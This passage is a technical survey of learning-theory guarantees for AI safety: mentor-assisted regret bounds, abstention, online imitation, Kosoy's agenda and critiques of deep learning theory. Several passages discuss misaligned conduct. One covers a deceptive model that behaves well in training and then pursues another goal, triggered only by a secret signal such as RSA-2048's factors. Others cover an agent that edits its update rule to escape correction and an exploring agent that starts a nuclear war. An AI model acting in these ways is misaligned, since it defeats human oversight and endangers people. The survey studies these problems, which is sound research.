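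The construction divides the interval into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and the other is harmless at the edges and most dangerous in the middle. When the agent asks a question in one section, it learns nothing about which action is safe in the others.

With a million rounds, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, the agent has no answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. On average, a wrong action has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but over that many rounds the expected number of catastrophes is more than 11, and the chance of having no catastrophe at all is roughly 1 in 77,000.

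With a million sections, each would be so narrow that local generalization would keep the risk of a wrong action below one in two million. The agent would then have at least a 61% chance of surviving even if it were always wrong. The proof therefore uses more sections than questions, but fewer sections than rounds.

### Making the remaining errors cheap

The number of sections in the construction grows with *T*, so the mentor's possible policies form a class of infinite VC dimension. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if it knows a smaller class that contains the mentor's policy. This smaller class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the inputs are smoothed.

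Their algorithm runs Hedge on a finite list of policies that approximates the class. It queries the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and updates the weights only in those rounds. Before taking an action on its own, it also finds the nearest earlier input at which the mentor took the same action, and queries the mentor if that input is too far from the current one.

Hedge limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits the damage from each disagreement. If the mentor took the same action at an input within distance ε, local generalization limits the added risk to *L*ε. The total added risk is therefore at most the number of errors times *L*ε.

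A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), proves that other learners with good bounds can replace Hedge, including Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm. Suppose the Littlestone dimension is 10, each input is one number between 0 and 1, *L* is 1, and the run lasts 100 million rounds. The agent checks a random 1% of its decisions with the mentor and asks for help whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.0001 away. The mentor can correct the underlying learner at most 10 times before the learner knows the right policy. Since the agent checks only 1% of its decisions, it makes at most 1,000 errors on average. Each error adds a risk of at most 0.0001, so with a perfectly safe mentor the total chance of a catastrophe is at most 10%.

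For a run of a trillion rounds, the agent checks 0.1% of its decisions and lowers the distance limit to one millionth. It may now make 10,000 errors, but the total risk is at most 1%. The number of errors grows like *T*^(1/4), while the risk of each falls like *T*^(−1/2).

For one-dimensional inputs, the original algorithm's regret falls faster, as *T*^(−1/3) up to a logarithmic factor, but it needs about *T*^(5/6) queries, compared with *T*^(3/4) in the follow-up. It is still unknown whether any algorithm can handle every class of finite VC dimension with fully adversarial inputs, although Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that this is possible for some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension.

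### States that the agent cannot leave

An agent usually has to achieve something as well as avoid catastrophe. The 2025 follow-up models this as a Markov decision process, in which each action affects the probabilities of the next state. Some states may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent.

Without extra information, no learner can succeed in an environment where one error can be irreversible. In the problem Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which before it acts.

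This problem doesn't show up under many definitions of regret because they evaluate the comparator on the states the agent reached. In Hell every action is equally bad, so an agent that ends up there has almost no regret under these definitions. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's run with a separate run in which the mentor starts from the same state and makes every decision. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is *T* − 1, nearly the largest possible.

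The algorithm for avoiding catastrophe also provably gives sublinear regret under this definition, without any changes. The agent never sees its payoffs, so the same run satisfies the catastrophe bound for every payoff function that fits the assumptions. The proof uses payoffs that measure how much the agent's actions shift the probabilities of future states away from the mentor's. A run can lose at most one unit per round, so if the total shift is at most 1%, the loss from ending up in worse states is at most 1% of the maximum reward. In the example with a trillion rounds, the regret is therefore at most about 10 billion units.

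### Caution without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that cannot ask for help. In each round, the agent can follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The policy works well on familiar inputs, which lie near zero, and its reward changes gradually as the input changes.

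Many standard algorithms try everything once, which can be disastrous when one error can be irreversible. If inputs very far from familiar ones are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But if every input is far from familiar ones, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether acting is worthwhile, and sublinear regret is impossible.

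Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on every input farther from zero than ln *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. For a trillion rounds, this limit is about 28. The algorithm divides the remaining region into small cubes and acts in each one until the results show that acting there does harm. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its regret grows more slowly than *T*.

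This guarantee is weaker than the one with a mentor because the regret is sublinear rather than subconstant. The agent learns by accepting errors that each cause a loss of up to about *L* ln *T*. Liaw and Plaut note that in their model every error becomes tolerable if the run is long enough, which is not true of a fatal crash.

The bound is also large. With one input dimension, and ignoring constants, it exceeds a million units over a million rounds, which is worse than the guarantee for never acting. Over a trillion rounds, it is about 8% of the maximum, plus the loss from abstaining on distant inputs. With ten dimensions, it becomes informative only after about 10^390 rounds. Many systems also have no action that is always safe. For example, stopping can be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

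*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves a related limit on what abstention can achieve. For any α between 0 and 1, some opponent can force a learner to make on the order of *T*^α wrong predictions or *T*^(1−α) abstentions that count against it over *T* rounds. With α = 1/2 and a million rounds, that means on the order of 1,000 wrong predictions or 1,000 such abstentions. To bring its expected number of errors to zero as *T* grows, a learner has to abstain in a constant share of rounds. The paper's own algorithm does worse than this limit. For linear classifiers with ten inputs and α = 1/4, its bound on abstentions exceeds the number of rounds until *T* passes about 5 × 10^18, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

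Plaut and colleagues' algorithms with a mentor make each error less dangerous but don't eliminate errors either, so they depend heavily on local generalization.

### The same assumptions for a large network

The agent must know a policy class that contains the mentor's policy, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the class's dimension. For a network with 8 billion 16-bit weights, the halving argument shows only that the Littlestone dimension is at most 128 billion. With this value and one-dimensional inputs, the bound on the chance of a catastrophe would fall to 10% only after about 3 × 10^48 rounds. Large networks can also represent the policies in the impossibility proof, since a single layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons can assign either action to each of the 10,000 sections.

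Computation is an obstacle even for small classes. With a VC dimension of 10, one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the list of policies for Hedge can reach about 10^56 entries. Plaut and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The assumption about distance is harder to assess. Prompts that ask for 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug differ by one character, so counting changed characters would be a dangerous way to measure similarity. Plaut and colleagues reply that the inputs may be in any suitable encoding, and that the agent only needs to find the distance to the nearest earlier answer. If a tumour's risk jumps at a diameter of 3 mm, a good encoding would place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. A network's internal features might provide such an encoding, but nobody has shown that they satisfy local generalization everywhere. Plaut and colleagues compare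 this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem. If the network keeps learning, its features may also change in ways that put old answers near the wrong inputs.

The agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks a question both fall only like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions in the encoding, so they fall more slowly the larger *n* is. With ten dimensions and the other numbers as before, an agent that runs for a trillion rounds asks in about 28% of them, and the bound on the risk is still a vacuous 285%. With 4,096 dimensions, it would ask in 99.6% of 10 trillion rounds. An initial set of recorded answers could reduce the number of questions, but the 2025 paper leaves this to future work.

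Finally, the mentor has to be safe and available. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a million rounds is 63%, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that people should perhaps avoid an application that has no safe mentor. The mentor must also know what to do in situations that are new to the agent. It must not tire or be open to persuasion, because the proof assumes that its policy is fixed.

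The agent also needs each answer before it acts. If 10,000 copies of a model each made one decision per second and shared everything they learned, they would ask about 5 million questions in a one-day run with one-dimensional inputs. Liaw and Plaut mention the growing number of deployed systems as a reason to study agents without a mentor.

### Imitating a demonstrator

A Bayesian learner can decide when to ask for help without measuring the distance between inputs. It keeps several models of its mentor and asks for help when the models disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this idea to an agent that imitates a human mentor, called the demonstrator. The environment and the demonstrator's behaviour can involve chance and depend on everything that has happened so far, and the environment never resets.

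The imitator starts with a countable list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. In each round, it ranks the models from most to least probable. It considers a model if the model's probability is at least α times the total probability of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious.

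For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to swerving, while another assigns 0.6 to braking and 0.4 to swerving. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1, and defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3.

As long as the demonstrator's true policy is in the set the imitator is considering, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the true policy has prior probability *w*, the chance that it is ever excluded from that set is at most α/*w*, which is 0.1% when α is a thousandth of *w*.

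This gives a strong guarantee. If the demonstrator would never do something, the chance that the imitator ever does it is at most α/*w*, however long the run, provided the environment responds to both in the same way. But "never" must mean with probability exactly zero. The usual output layer of a language model gives every token a positive probability, so a class of such models contains no demonstrator that gives any action zero probability.

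Cohen and colleagues prove a much weaker bound for events that are merely unlikely under the demonstrator. If *w* is 1/1,000, α is 1/100,000, and the imitator has ten actions, then over 1,000 rounds the bound is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about one in 10^(270 million). The bound is this weak partly because the imitator may defer very often.

The limit on deferrals applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of deferring in each round. The expected sum is at most |*A*|·(24/*w* + 12)/α³, where |*A*| is the number of actions. Because this bound is finite even for an endless run, the imitator must defer less and less often. With the numbers above, however, the bound is 2.4 × 10^20, so the imitator could defer in every round of any realistic run.

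Since α must be smaller than *w*, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/*w*^4. If the demonstrator's policy has prior probability *w* = 2^−100, the bound exceeds 10^120, whereas a Bayesian majority vote makes at most 100 mistakes about a deterministic policy with the same prior. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

Actual performance can be far better than the bound. In a small simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million possible demonstrators and α = 10^−14. Over 32,768 rounds, it requested help about 487 times on average, compared with a theoretical limit of around 2 × 10^50, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

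An initial period of pure demonstration can also help, because it usually raises the probability of the true model. But it helps little if most wrong models agree with the true one during that period. Cohen and colleagues describe a case where one wrong model first disagrees with the true one in round 1, another in round 2, and so on, so the data exclude only one model at a time.

They also acknowledge that their assumption of realizability is often infeasible, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly.

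### Delegating risky decisions

An imitator aims only to match its demonstrator. But in delegative reinforcement learning, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2019, an agent can do better than its mentor in an environment with traps. According to the summary in Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper, the agent's average regret goes to zero as it gives more weight to the distant future, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. This holds even if the mentor usually acts suboptimally.

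The proof assumes a finite number of states and possible environments. The bound grows in proportion to the number of states, which is about 10^30 if 100 yes/no attributes describe a state. The agent also has to calculate each environment's probability after every observation. Plaut and colleagues object that a real-world agent never meets exactly the same state twice, so they use distance to relate states. Kosoy's method doesn't need a distance and avoids their exponential dependence on dimension.

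### A deceptive model that fits all the data

The online post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents the imitation result as an answer to the problem of inner alignment, which is getting a trained model to pursue the objective that its training rewards. A deceptive model might behave well in training to be released, and then pursue a different goal.

In the discussion, a critic argued that realizability doesn't rule this out. The true model may have a positive prior probability, but a deceptive model that behaves identically in training may have a higher one. For example, if the deceptive model starts out eight times as probable, it stays eight times as probable after any amount of training data. A learner that picks the most probable model will choose the deceptive one. The critic thought this kind of learner describes SGD better than one that keeps the full set of probabilities.

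Another participant replied that this objection amounts to denying realizability and has little to do with the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference. This participant meant realizability in the Bayesian sense, where the guarantee depends on the true environment's prior probability, so one can treat that environment as a random draw from the prior. If the developers also draw the training environments from this prior, a model can't distinguish training from deployment, so one that fails often enough in deployment would also fail in training.

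The critic agreed that realizability is the difficulty if the term has this meaning, but seriously doubted that the assumption could apply in practice.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator can handle the deceptive model in this example without the stronger assumption. It keeps both models under consideration and defers to the demonstrator as soon as they predict different actions, so it is enough that the true model's prior probability isn't too low. A method that produces a single network, such as SGD, has no second model to compare it with, so its training must cover the situations in which a deceptive model would misbehave. To this extent, the difference between SGD and a full Bayesian learner matters, because it determines which form of realizability the argument requires.

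The stronger form can also require a very large amount of testing. If a model fails with probability δ on average over the prior, it may fail with probability up to δ/*w* in a particular environment with prior probability *w*. Keeping this below 1% when *w* is 1/1,000 requires an average failure rate below one in 100,000, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. If *w* is 2^−100, it takes more than 10^32 trials.

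One participant pointed out that testing a system in *n* artificial environments, each for as long as its intended use, reduces the probability of failure to about 1/*n*. This takes a lot of testing, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with the length of use. Another participant replied that this works for models that fail at random, but not for those that fail only on a particular signal. Participants called this the RSA-2048 problem, after a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the number's factors will pass every test by people who don't know them.

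Another proposal was to train a network in artificial environments to ask for help when it is unsure. Asking would earn a reward of 0. A correct prediction would earn a small positive reward, and one that gave some outcome far too high a probability would earn a negative reward. With one choice of settings, a perfect prediction would earn 0.1, and one that gave an outcome twice its true probability would earn −0.8. This penalty resembles the imitator's caution about overestimating the probability of any action. But a critic replied that nothing guarantees the trained network would try to earn this reward, which is the inner alignment problem again.

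## Assurance or clarification: what researchers think the bounds are for

No bound described so far certifies that a large network is safe, but researchers keep proving new ones. Some hope that better theorems will eventually support such a certificate. Others value the theorems for showing which assumptions matter and which goals are out of reach, even when the bounds' numerical values are useless. Critics would rather predict how networks typically behave.

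### Regret bounds as the criterion for safety

Since 2018 Vanessa Kosoy has pursued the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents and use it for alignment. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* calls the approach "desiderata-first". Kosoy starts with a precise criterion for an algorithm to be safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet it. Researchers more often start with an algorithm that might lead to powerful AI and look for a way to make it safe.

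The criterion is usually a regret bound. To the extent that the reward in the bound reflects what people want, a proof of low regret is a proof of alignment. In the status report *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues that the bound should hold in every environment the theory allows. A Bayesian agent may do as well as possible on average over many hypothetical environments, but it will run in only one, where a good average guarantees little. A bound for each environment also indicates how much data the agent needs, which helps determine, for instance, whether it could learn human values in a practical amount of time.

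Kosoy wants assurance from such proofs but also values clarification. Kosoy compares them to proofs in cryptography, where a secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. People must still check that a proof's assumptions hold in the actual system, but this is easier than checking a chain of informal arguments, any of which may hide an assumption. Kosoy also thinks that experiments alone can't show how results extend to new architectures or larger scales, and that the theory's concepts are useful even to people who never calculate anything, just as engineers reason better about engines if they understand heat and entropy.

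Kosoy's agenda has three stages: establish what a learner could achieve with the available information, then allow computing time that grows with the number of hypotheses, and only then look for a fast, practical algorithm. For a large network, the second stage could still mean checking every setting of the weights. Kosoy links the gap between the second and third stages to the puzzle of why training deep networks works even though the general problem is intractable. Mainstream researchers already study that puzzle, so Kosoy gives it low priority and accepts designs that would need similar luck.

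A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* makes the bolder claim that deep reinforcement learning already satisfies regret bounds under some natural prior. On this view, researchers just don't know yet how to describe the prior or how fast the regret shrinks. The claim is hard to test because almost any learner looks good under a prior that favours the problems it happens to solve. It has little content until someone describes the prior without looking at the learner's results.

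Others in these discussions suspect that no algorithm of human-level ability has strong formal guarantees. The familiar guarantees are for problems such as choosing repeatedly among a few slot machines, which don't require the learner to invent new concepts.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises a different problem. A regret bound assumes a particular update rule and hypothesis class, but an agent that can edit itself may change both. It could make itself less sensitive to feedback, or remove the hypotheses that matter for safety. In the earlier example of gradient descent on convex losses, a step size of 0.1 limits regret to 100,000 over a million rounds. If the agent cuts its step size to 0.0001, training still runs but corrects very little, and the bound rises to 50 million, which is vacuous when each round can add at most one unit of regret.

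In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but unsure whether it would do so in time. Work in this tradition continues. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation is needed, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with conventional ones.

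### Accurate averages instead of worst-case bounds

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues for a theory modelled on physics, called learning mechanics, that would describe how training proceeds and predict overall quantities such as the test loss. The paper notes that this kind of research prioritises accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. One advantage of such predictions is that experiments can refute them, whereas a very loose bound remains true whatever the network does.

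Simon and colleagues give the choice of learning rate as one example. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at every size. Maximal-update parameterization (μP) changes how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width, which keeps the best learning rate almost the same. Developers can then find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. The theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues admit that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at realistic widths.

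They credit statistical learning theory with complete guarantees for simple learners, but say networks train and generalize better than it can guarantee or explain. They think its modern form is right that training favours simple functions and that very large networks are easier to optimize, but it has yet to show how training produces these effects. They expect the explanation to depend on special properties of natural data, so a theorem about all possible data would miss it.

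On safety, Simon and colleagues argue that governments will probably need to regulate AI and will struggle to regulate something nobody can describe clearly. A theory that identifies the important variables could make oversight easier. It could also give mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks, a firmer basis, but describing a system better doesn't limit how badly it can behave.

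They also expect their theory to fail in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and accept this in exchange for a simple picture. This may be a serious drawback for safety, because attackers handcraft their prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million and its loss on that prompt is 100 times the usual. The average loss then rises by about 0.01%, so a theory that predicts the average to within 1% would not reveal the problem.

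### How much of classical theory survives

Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, criticizes bounds more harshly. In his view, classical theory starts from mistaken assumptions, studies the wrong limits and metrics, and pursues the wrong goals. He thinks researchers compete to improve vacuous bounds that serve mainly as "political benchmarks", when they should be explaining experimental results such as double descent, where test error rises and then falls again as a network grows.

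Hoogland's complaint about metrics is that VC dimension and similar measures describe a whole class of networks, when what matters is the structure within the class. This applies to mistake bounds too, because the Littlestone dimension also describes a whole class. His complaint about assumptions applies less well to mistake bounds, because it targets the framework in which a learner minimizes its average error on a sample, and online learning needs no sample from a fixed distribution.

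Hoogland prefers singular learning theory. A commenter replied that a theory of deep learning should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that singular learning theory didn't yet do so either. Hoogland agreed that he had not yet presented enough evidence for his view.

The 2026 LessWrong post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* blames the decline of the classical approach on Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment. It notes that the experiment also shows that bounds based on uniform stability fail. Uniform stability is the property that removing any one training example barely changes the loss on any other input. These bounds depend only on the hypothesis class and the training algorithm, and both stayed the same when the labels were randomized.

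A reader asked what the experiment would have shown if the capacity measures had been right. The author answered that networks would have failed to fit random labels, or would have needed perhaps 100 times as many steps as with true labels. The networks did fit random labels, and needed only 1.5 to 3.5 times as many steps.

Another reader objected that a standard 2014 textbook already contained a way around the problem. Theorists can divide a huge class into many smaller ones and give the simpler ones tighter bounds. A network that ends up in a simple subclass then has a good guarantee, even though the whole class can fit random labels. On this reading, the experiment shows only that theorists had not found the right measure of simplicity. The compression certificates for trained networks support this objection, because they use the same idea and some are non-vacuous.

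A few days later the same author published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, which credits work on infinitely wide networks, including the research behind μP, with steady progress and predictions that experiments had confirmed. That work is average-case theory, however, and the post still calls the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for older approaches based on uniform convergence and PAC-Bayes. This goes too far if it means that no PAC-Bayes bound can give useful information about a trained network, since several such bounds are better than the trivial value.

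In a separate online debate about singular learning theory, one participant defended VC theory as an adequate account of generalization when data are unlimited. For a class of VC dimension *d*, a learner that finds the best-fitting rule comes within ε of the best error rate in the class after roughly *d*/ε² independent examples. With enough data, the learner's preferences among rules therefore don't matter. The participant conceded that the theory is inadequate when data are scarce enough for these preferences to matter, and that it provides very little information about how a learner will do on inputs from a new source.

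How much data counts as unlimited depends on the network. If the class can label all the training examples in every possible way, *d* is at least the number of examples, and the bound on ε is 100% or more. The image classifiers in the random-label experiment are roughly in this situation. In pretraining, by contrast, if *d* were 8 billion, 15 trillion independent examples would bring ε down to about 2.3 percentage points, ignoring constants. But the tokens within a document are far from independent, and nobody has proved that SGD finds the best-fitting network. The defence is therefore strongest for models with far more training data than weights, and it explains little about fine-tuning on small data sets.

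### What the UK programme asks for

The UK's AI Security Institute, which published the research agenda on asymptotic guarantees, also lists questions for outside researchers as part of its Alignment Project. In *Learning Theory*, it asks for both bounds and measurements.

The bounds it requests include upper limits on how fast a model forgets its safety constraints during further fine-tuning and on the probability that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) remain after a model has learned to check its own output. The most ambitious request is for an algorithm whose regret per round goes to zero even if the environment contains traps and the learner's class does not contain the true environment. Existing theorems mostly handle these two difficulties separately.

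The measurements concern training itself. AISI wants to know which few variables describe a training run well enough to predict its outcome, and whether developers could use them to detect early that a model is becoming deceptive. Simon and colleagues have a similar goal. AISI adds that without such a theory, developers are building very powerful systems by trial and error.

Kosoy has proposed ambiguous online learning, in which the learner may give several labels at once. An answer counts as correct if at least one label is right and none is predictably wrong. AISI asks whether this setting's version of the Littlestone dimension, a worst-case quantity, can be extended to deep networks. It also asks whether this version could be used as a measurement, and whether it predicts resistance to jailbreaks better than the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

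A vacuous mistake bound could still be informative, since a number can be far too large and still rank systems correctly. But two networks with the same architecture belong to the same class, so the dimension of that class can't distinguish them, even if only one resists jailbreaks. To tell them apart, researchers would have to define a narrower class, perhaps the functions that a particular training process can reach, and find a way to estimate its dimension.

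Online training limits only average regret, so for high-stakes uses AISI asks whether a system could apply similar techniques to possible actions before taking any of them.

### What a theorem shows when its number is useless

A lower bound can rule out a whole line of research. Because an adversary can force any learner to keep making mistakes on a single threshold forever, nobody needs to look for a cleverer algorithm that gives ordinary networks a finite mistake bound without further assumptions. But this result doesn't show which assumption to add. A margin solves the problem for thresholds, but so does some randomness in the inputs or a loss that barely counts tiny errors. A paper that proves a bound with a margin shows that the margin is sufficient, and readers can easily mistake this for proof that it is necessary.

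Kosoy's password game illustrates how a theorem can show that a goal is unrealistic. An agent types digits into a terminal and receives a reward only while it is logged in. A wrong password sends it back to the start, so there are no traps. With a 40-bit password, the environment is simple to describe, and an agent that knows the password needs only about 40 steps to log in. One might therefore hope for a regret bound that grows slowly with the length of the description and the number of steps. A bound equal to the square root of 40 × 40 × *T*, for instance, would be 40 million for a run of *T* = 10^12 steps.

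No agent can achieve this. In 10^12 steps it can try about 25 billion passwords, or 2.3% of the total, so it will probably never log in, and its expected regret is about 99% of the maximum. The result shows that a short description and an easy route to the reward are not enough for fast learning. It isn't evidence that the agent is badly designed, because nobody could guess the password faster. A realistic guarantee must also exclude such puzzles or stop counting failure at them as regret.

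Impossibility results can also force people to state what they assume about the world. In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a critic complained that theories of generalization avoid assumptions about real data, although the random-label experiment shows that some are necessary. A defender replied that infra-Bayesianism does assume that some partial description of the world is both true and useful enough to earn a good reward. The critic found this assumption reasonable but thought the theory had not yet made much progress on neural networks. Simon and colleagues likewise treat a worst-case theorem as a reason to study what natural data have in common. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single method generalizes on completely arbitrary data.

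Upper bounds can suggest what to measure, but those suggestions need testing. Norm-based bounds suggested measuring the size of the weights, but the bounds rose with more data while the error fell. Convex optimization theory was more useful. Although its bound's numerical value was meaningless, the bound's shape helped Schaipp and colleagues choose learning-rate schedules.

A clearly wrong number can also be informative. In the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, its author compares the random-label experiment to the dispute over Lord Kelvin's estimate of the sun's age. Kelvin got about 20 million years, but biologists needed hundreds of millions for evolution. The author argues that more work in classical mechanics would not have fixed the estimate, because Kelvin didn't know about nuclear energy. But the conflict did show that an assumption was wrong. Similarly, the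 random-label experiment showed that a small hypothesis class isn't what makes networks generalize.

### When the worst case is a bad guide

It is a mistake to read a vacuous bound as a prediction, because a bound of 100% on the error rate is compatible with an actual error rate of 5%. According to the post on the random-label experiment, if the VC bounds were roughly tight, no network with even 100,000 weights should be able to do anything useful on new data. Anyone who had taken this as design advice would have rejected the networks that soon outperformed every other method on ImageNet, but the theorems didn't imply that those networks should be rejected.

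Lower bounds are harder to dismiss, but they too can discourage people from using methods that work. Learning a neural network exactly is NP-complete in general, so probably no fast algorithm can do it for every data set. Practitioners still train networks successfully, because the data they care about are not the hardest possible.

The search for provable results can also lead theorists to study the wrong kind of network. Theorists can scale the output of the *N* neurons in a layer of an infinitely wide network in two ways. If they divide it by √*N*, each weight moves by only about 1/√*N* during training, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. This let theorists prove that training converges and derive non-trivial generalization bounds. But real networks change their features as they learn, and according to *Maybe I was too harsh on deep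 learning theory (three days ago)*, ordinary small networks have outperformed their linear counterparts. If theorists divide by *N* instead, the features do change, which is closer to real training, but for several years theorists could analyze this version only for networks with two layers.

The guarantee itself may be undesirable for safety. A critic of Kosoy's agenda argued that an agent has to try things out if its regret is to vanish in every possible environment. Suppose the agent sees a 5% chance that a nuclear war would be good in the long run, because it would eliminate other dangerous technology. A common learning method repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it. An agent using this method would have a 5% chance of starting a war in each period of learning. The critic thought that people avoid such disasters by reasoning about them in advance,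 and that this works better than learning theory can prove.

Kosoy agreed that no agent can learn safely in all environments and wanted to consider only those where an agent can learn about a trap before reaching it. Kosoy suggested one possible approach, a prior that gives less weight to hypotheses under which the agent's initial, peaceful policy would do badly. The agent would then probably reject the case for war without testing it. But its restraint would come from the prior, and the regret bound would not show whether people had chosen the prior well.
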